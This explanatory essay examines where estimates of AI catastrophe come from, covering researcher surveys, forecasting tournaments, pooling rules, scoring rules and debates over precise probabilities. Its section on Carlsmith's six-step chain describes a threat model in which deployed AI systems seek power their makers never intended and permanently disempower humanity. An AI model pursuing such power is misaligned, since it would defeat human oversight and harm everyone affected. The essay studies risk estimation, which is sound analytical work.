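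Raters can also agree on a score that means little. In the White House study, 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for their commitment on watermarking audio and images, the highest-scoring of the eight commitments. But half of the companies make no models that produce audio or images, so they met the commitment without doing anything. Two raters would easily agree on those companies' scores, but a high kappa would not make the scores a sign of good practice.

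Low agreement can reflect different views of what deserves credit rather than a flaw in the scoring. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. A rater who thinks a company should be judged on its conduct as a whole would have refused the point after reading the same documents. A clearer rule would make the two raters agree, but only by choosing one of these views in advance.

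The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Its panel includes machine-learning professors, a scholar of international governance and the founder of a youth advocacy group. If three reviewers gave a company an A because it does more than the law requires, and three gave it an F because they consider what it is building too dangerous, the average would be a C, which none of them thinks is right. A larger panel with the same split would give that C a smaller standard error, but changing who sits on the panel would still change the grade.

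## Where do probabilities of AI catastrophe come from?

Experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ even more than reviewers' grades. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

Many of the best-known figures answer different questions. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported his estimate alongside two others. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives extinction a 10% to 20% chance, with no date, and Amodei gives a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that people survive. *Will AI kill us all—or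 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

A condition like Williams's can change an estimate a lot. Someone who thinks the risk is 70% without regulation and 5% with it, and that regulation is 80% likely, would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5%, or 18%.

People who give a probability of AI catastrophe in interviews or posts rarely explain how they reached it. Researchers who want a documented estimate usually survey many people, multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, or model one kind of harm in detail.

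### Surveying AI researchers

The most cited survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, wrote to researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Of those they contacted, 15% took part, a total of 2,778 people. Each answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assigned at random:

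| Cause in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

A journalist could accurately report the first result as either 5%, the median, or 16%, the mean. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers. Neither figure describes most respondents well, since the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points.

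The median has also been suspiciously steady. On a broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, it was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. People like round numbers, so a large group answering exactly 5% can probably keep the median there even as other answers change.

The answers were also inconsistent across wordings. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the last version of the question should have the lowest probability of the three, but it has the highest. Its mean is 3.2 points above the first version's, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

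Other changes in wording had larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The aggregate forecasts gave the first milestone a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance by 2116, although the two are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues take such effects as a sign that even aggregate answers may be inaccurate.

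The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, found an extreme case of estimates changing with how the question was asked. When its researchers showed college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the graduates' estimates of AI extinction risk fell by a factor of almost a million.

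Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that her respondents' 5% stood for a tiny probability. She points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone whose true guess was 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, whereas the lightning result would suggest that more thought lowers the number.

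### Who answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the way the question framed extinction, and other critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. But the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Grace also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that researchers already worried about AI risk didn't produce the median, though respondents may still have differed in subtler ways from the 85% who didn't reply.

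*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. It surveyed people attending a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Some of the gap between these answers and the AI Impacts results may come from changes to the wording, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and two more years of AI progress.

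AI researchers look much less worried when they are asked a different sort of question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because someone can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. But a headline that "half of AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" suggests a more worried profession than the London survey does.

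AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### Experts against forecasters

Survey respondents answer quickly and alone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, gave people months to study the questions and argue. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, and report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

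| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Organisers paid participants for persuading others, yet few changed their minds, and a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The precision of the 0.38% figure comes only from taking a median, as the middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from almost nothing to 1%.

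The institute now also runs a standing panel, which began in November 2025 with 339 experts. In its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, it asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Respondents answered separately for a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is merely a capable assistant by 2030, and a world of rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians:

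| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress increases the probability roughly fivefold. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is 12.5, and it would change a lot if the median expert had written 0.1% instead of 0.08%. The table also doesn't give an overall probability, because that depends on how likely each kind of progress is.

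These figures can look very inconsistent with those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mainly because that survey set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The survey counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, whereas the panel's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people.

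Definitions may not explain all of the difference between the two surveys. The panel's experts also gave a median of 62% for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. If the other survey's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied figure is lower, and the panel may not count slow harms such as unemployment as events. Still, a group that rates risks one by one can easily end up with a total that few of its members would accept.

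### Five people, three answers

Any group estimate also depends on how the individual estimates are combined. Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Their mean is 15.2% and their median is 5%, close to the mean and median in the AI Impacts survey.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

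odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1.5. Their geometric mean is 0.0389, which converts back to a probability of 3.7%. The rules respond very differently when one expert changes his or her mind:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 15.2% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 15.2% | 5% | 1.0% |
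| Highest rises from 60% to 95% | 22.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

If the most sceptical expert's estimate drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three-quarters. As with the scorecards, a single estimate of zero would reduce it to zero. The median stays the same in both cases, which keeps cranks from distorting it but also means it doesn't reflect the view of an outlier who happens to be right.

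Each rule has a reasonable justification. If one of the five experts is right and there is no way to tell which, the mean is the correct probability. The geometric mean of odds handles new evidence more consistently. If all five learn something that triples their odds, it gives 10.4% whether their odds are pooled before or after the update. The mean gives 24.7% if each expert updates before averaging, but 35% if the averaging comes first.

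None of these rules is correct for every group, so a single pooled figure should come with the rule used and the spread of the individual answers. In this example, changing only the rule moves the result from about 4% to 15%.

### Multiplying six steps

A researcher can break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, instead of asking for one number. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this for one scenario, in which AI systems seek power that their makers never meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last two columns show every estimate lowered or raised by ten percentage points, with a cap at 100%.

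| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
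| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Ten points is a small change for judgements like these, yet the highest total is about eight times the lowest. The extremes occur only if Carlsmith erred in the same direction at every step. If his errors were unrelated and typically about ten points, the total would usually fall between about 3% and 8%. But a person who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about the others. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022.

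Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and their totals varied far more, from well below 0.001% to above 75%. Splitting the estimate into steps let readers see where the reviewers disagreed, but it did not bring their totals closer together.

A common objection is that long chains push the final probability down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to put 98% on anything uncertain, so they give each step a moderate probability, and the product is small. Someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 26% from six steps, 11% from ten and 1% from twenty, however strong the evidence. People may also forget, when estimating each step, to assume that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems have already done enormous damage despite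 everyone's efforts, that is a reason to expect further failures.

The number of steps is partly the analyst's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a closely related argument but lists situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge that it is an AI and whether it is in training, as a separate precondition. An analyst who splits a step in two has to give each half a higher probability than the original step, and may not raise them enough.

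The chain can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith's total covers only power-seeking, and he notes that there are many other reasons to worry about AI, so the total can't serve as his estimate of the overall risk.

Defenders of the method have some good replies. Six steps is fairly few, and Carlsmith conditioned each on the ones before it. An analyst can also check for the bias by estimating the conclusion directly and investigating if the two figures disagree. There is an opposite bias too, since people often find a detailed scenario more believable than they should, and putting a number on every step makes it harder to skip over the weak ones. The bias from multiplying is real, but its size depends on who is estimating. The product is best treated as a summary of six opinions that readers can replace with their own.

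### From a benchmark score to harm

Risk models apply the same arithmetic to more specific harms, for which some inputs can come from data. In 2025, SaferAI ran a pilot study in which experts looked at results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises for AI models, and estimated how much a model with a given score would help attackers. It then built nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and language models acting as simulated experts supply the estimates as ranges, and a Monte Carlo simulation combines them.

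A made-up example shows how ranges of this kind combine. Suppose experts are 90% confident in each of these:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Additional attackers | 10 | 100 |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 2 | 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Loss from a successful attack | $1 million | $10 million |

Each range covers a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range covers a factor of 100, from $2 million to $200 million a year, with a median of $20 million. The mean is about $53 million because a few very bad outcomes pull it up. If the experts' estimates are all too low or all too high, the loss could be anywhere from $200,000 to $2 billion a year.

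An interval this wide is useful because it keeps readers from treating $20 million as a measurement and shows which inputs most need better data. But it covers only the uncertainty that the experts put into the model. If attackers find a method the model omits, the true loss can fall outside the range, and running the simulation more times won't help.

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler version of this approach to ask experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Over ten years, a yearly chance of 0.3% becomes about 3%, and 1.5%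 becomes about 14%.

This is more useful than a bare p(doom) because people can check whether the condition has been met. The institute reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already met it by April 2025. Estimating the risk of an epidemic still requires judgement, because the test measures a model's knowledge of virology, and the experts had to guess how much that knowledge would help someone with a laboratory and bad intentions.

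### Too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind companies or academics doing so. But they object to governments relying on probability estimates of extinction risk. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they could accept, so it must be able to explain where its probability came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify such a probability and argue that each fails for AI extinction.

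Probabilities of AI catastrophe come from personal judgement, because forecasters have neither sufficiently similar past cases to count nor an adequate theory to calculate from. Car insurers can count similar past cases, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Physics links the size of an asteroid impact to its frequency and effects, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics. In the tournament, the estimates of a high-end AI expert and a low-end superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

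Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the common practice of trusting a forecaster's personal judgement about extinction because of their good record. They say that success at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction, and that scoring rules barely penalise overestimating rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two predicted separate sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

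Those numbers are much smaller if both people answer the same questions, because most of the luck cancels out. The thought experiment then needs roughly 100,000 questions, of which only about 1,000 concern events with a true chance below 1%. That is still a lot, but no longer absurd. The stronger part of the argument is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that combining many opinions doesn't solve the problem, because the opinions may share a bias. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also encourage caution, since a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can receive an infinite penalty. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of estimates does best to report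 the higher end.

The scoring point is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in 10 should report the average, which is about 5%. That is far above the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, but it follows from the forecaster's beliefs and isn't exaggerated. Selection bias is a more serious worry. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the people who want restrictive policies carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in politics, but it can't show that the estimates are too high.

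Finally, they argue that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance, multiplied by the harm, can seem to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. Mistaking a 0.01% chance for a 1% chance would then have enormous consequences. So they want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their own claims that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. The reader added that a good policy should still look sensible if the risk turns out to be high. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says that deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is always a bet on the future, and she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She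 doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable, and says it is often better to respond with urgent, more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers.

These replies don't justify any particular figure. An official who feeds 3% into a cost-benefit calculation would get a result about eight times as large as one who uses 0.38%, and neither could show the other to be wrong. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much less effective against using the estimates only as evidence that many informed people don't consider the risk negligible. Grace says the surveys matter partly because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

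Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. Policymakers need to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, but a plain p(doom) mixes the danger with whatever people are expected to do about it. An analyst can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering human action, but can't do the same for AI, because people build the technology and companies make it more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

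Some forecasts are conditional on what is done to reduce the risks. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated every risk twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic mitigations. With mitigations, the number of risks rated as having a more than 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 fell from 18 to 5. This comparison is more useful to a government than either count alone, provided the experts had similar mitigations in mind.

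## When does a more exact probability carry more information?

The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is more exact than "under 1%". The extra digits carry information if forecasts tend to be more accurate with them than after rounding. Where researchers know the outcomes, they can test this with scoring rules, formulas that grade forecasts against what happened.

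### Two scoring rules

Forecasts can be judged on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70% of them. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is calibrated but has no resolution.

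The Brier score reflects both. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) from the probability and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose that 20 out of 100 events happen:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
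| Ada | 20% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 80% for 20 events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen | 0 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Carl | The same two groups as Ben, but 95% and 20% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0925 |

Each score is 0.16 minus the resolution plus the calibration error. Someone who knows only the average would score 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Anyone who knew Carl's record could correct his forecasts by reading his 95% as 80%, but knowing Ada's record wouldn't help anyone improve hers, because she never distinguished one event from another.

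The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, with an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% for an event that happens. Under both rules, forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe.

### 1% or 5%?

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% and another says 5%:

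| Rule and forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Brier, 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0115 |
| Logarithmic, 1% | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Logarithmic, 5% | 2.996 | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Forecasting 5% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty and about 0.025 to the expected logarithmic penalty. The Brier figure is (0.05 − 0.01)², the same as for forecasting 54% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic rule penalises the first error almost eight times as heavily as the second, so it is better suited to rare disasters.

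Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 5%. If the event is never repeated, their scores can't show who was right. The event will probably not happen, and the 1% forecast will then score better. But that would also be the likely result if the true chance were 5%, and a forecast of 0% would have scored better still. An observer who began by thinking the two forecasts equally credible should move only from 50% to 51% in favour of the 1% forecast. If the event does happen, the odds shift five to one towards the 5% forecast, but if the event is human extinction, nobody would be left to use that evidence.

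The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 100 independent events of this kind. Researchers can sometimes create repeated events. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game. Its researchers can replay a game many times from the same position and see how often each outcome occurs, or change one thing and measure the effect. This can show how well a forecaster estimates probabilities in Freeciv, but researchers can't replay real-world events in the same way.

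### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Many intelligence analysts doubt that anyone can make fine distinctions between probabilities in world politics. Mark Lowenthal asks in his intelligence textbook how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*) tested whether more exact probabilities carry more information, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project competed in tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. Its 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Some worked alone and some in teams, and some received an hour of training in probability.

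Friedman and colleagues moved each of the volunteers' percentages to the middle of a broader category and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. With two categories, for example, every forecast above 50% became 75%. That tells readers about as much as the phrase "we assess that" in an intelligence report, which implies only that something is probably true. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official vocabulary for likelihood. One version of that vocabulary divides the scale into seven equal parts. Another, from 2015, has narrower categories at the ends, for chances of 5% or less and 95% or more.

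| Group | Two categories | Three | Seven equal | Seven, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |

The figures are average increases in the Brier score, so a higher figure means rounding did more damage. Rounding to two or three categories lost a lot of information in every group. Rounding to seven well-chosen categories kept nearly all of it, except among superforecasters, for whom the increase was 6.1%.

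The 562% is an average of the percentage changes on each question, so it overstates the typical loss. On easy questions, where the original score was almost zero, a small absolute loss becomes a huge percentage. The figure is not the increase in the superforecasters' average Brier score, which was 0.093. A 562% increase would take that to about 0.62, far worse than saying 50% every time. On the median question, using two categories made their score 142% worse, which is still a large loss.

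Rounding superforecasters' probabilities into seven equal categories reduced their accuracy mostly at the ends of the scale. In the lowest category (0 to 14%), rounding worsened their Brier score by 86% on average, compared with under 2% in the middle. For all volunteers, rounding in the lowest category worsened the score by 3.4% on average but slightly improved it on the median question. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, rounding improved both the mean and median scores, because many people had been too confident that something wouldn't happen.

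This matters for AI because most published estimates of extinction risk fall in that lowest category, where only the best forecasters reliably added information by being more exact. Because the categories were several percentage points wide, the study can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 0.04% one.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal categories at which rounding did no detectable harm. It averaged 6.1 across the questions and 11.3 for the average superforecaster, whose categories were therefore about nine percentage points wide. Volunteers who had training, worked in teams or answered more questions could make finer distinctions. Education, numeracy and thinking style made little difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy. Some of the benefit of answering more questions is statistical, because small rounding losses are easier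 to detect in a larger sample.

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they later learned the outcomes. The result held for the longer horizons in the data, but none was several years long. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe by 2100 gets no such feedback and has no series of similar cases to learn from. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk poorly because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock also worked on the rounding study.

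### The record on AI

Some shorter-range AI forecasts now have answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
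|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But they all depend on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is probably closer to that from one question, or about 3 to 1.

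The same forecasters overestimated progress on climate technology, so they aren't always too cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

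Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

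The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Alexander reports that earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving one in 2026 at 5%. One event happening after a 5% forecast wouldn't prove much, since one in twenty such events should happen. A long run of surprises in one direction is stronger evidence of a shared error, even though the questions overlap.

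Some people who took rapid progress most seriously made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But when Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Forecasts of benchmark results for the end of 2025 were also closer than Todd's summary might suggest. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the median for the Cybench hacking exercises was 20 points too low.

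### Does a good record carry over?

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give distinctly higher or lower estimates than the rest. Policymakers therefore cannot rely on the best short-run forecasters for an agreed estimate of extinction risk.

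That result is weaker than it sounds because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill, particularly when many concern unlikely events that didn't happen, and noise weakens any correlation. Even a strong correlation would show only what skilled forecasters believe about extinction, not whether they are right. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which should give a better measure of accuracy over several years.

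Forecasting skill may also be specific to a subject. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of the technical predictions held up, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves and then become agents. The political and cultural ones mostly failed, including a large surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. Nardo's explanation is that people can forecast capabilities by extending a trend on a graph, but have no such graph for how governments or the public will react. A forecast of AI catastrophe has to cover both capabilities and reactions, including whether companies deploy dangerous systems and whether governments stop them.

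A good record on capabilities can still improve a long-run estimate by improving the part that depends on capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave median estimates of 2% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks rapid progress 20% likely should put the overall risk at 3.6%. If that person concludes from the record of the past two years that rapid progress is 60% likely, the figure rises to 6.8%. The record supports the change from 20% to 60%, but it is no evidence for the 2% or the 10%, which come from the experts' judgement about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

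### One number or a range?

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single probability. James Joyce holds that when evidence is ambiguous or incomplete, a person should have a set of probabilities that includes every one the evidence doesn't rule out. On this view, an exact degree of belief would be unreasonable even for someone with unlimited time and computing power, because the evidence doesn't support one.

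Elga (2010) quotes Joyce's argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* and illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Neither statistics nor symmetry helps to estimate the chance that the next object is toothpaste, and it seems natural to answer with a range such as 10% to 80%. When a biased coin has landed heads on 83% of thousands of tosses, however, the evidence supports a specific number. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe seems more like predicting the next object from the bag.

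Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines a bookmaker offering this person two bets on a claim, such as rain tomorrow, one right after the other. The person knows in advance that both bets are coming, learns nothing new between them and cares only about money.

- Bet A: lose $10 if the claim is true, win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: win $15 if the claim is true, lose $10 if it is false.

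Accepting both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so rejecting both is worse whatever happens. Elga's main premise is that a rational person must therefore accept at least one. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, so it is worth taking when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, so it is worth taking when p is above 40%. Someone with an exact probability p always accepts at least one bet, because every probability satisfies at least one of those conditions.

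Someone whose range is 10% to 80% has no such protection. Part of the range favours Bet A and part opposes it, so rejecting it seems permissible. The same is true of Bet B. That person could therefore reject both bets and give up a guaranteed $5.

A defender of ranges could tell people to bet according to the midpoint of their range, here 45%. But then they would value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45, and the range would make no practical difference. Elga asks why evidence too weak to fix an exact probability should be strong enough to fix an exact price. In a later correction, he accepted Sarah Moss's point that the midpoint rule is even worse than he had claimed, because people who follow it sometimes bet in ways that no rational person with exact probabilities would.

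Another defence is that refusing Bet A commits a person to accepting Bet B. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and is offered Bet B after refusing Bet A. Someone with the same beliefs who is offered only Bet B faces the same possible gains and losses from that point on, so Elga thinks rationality can't require Sally to accept the bet while allowing the other person to refuse it.

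Several philosophers reject Elga's argument. Isaac Levi had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that someone with imprecise probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that Elga's argument fails if an imprecise belief is a kind of vagueness, like the lack of a sharp line between tall and not tall. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case expected value.

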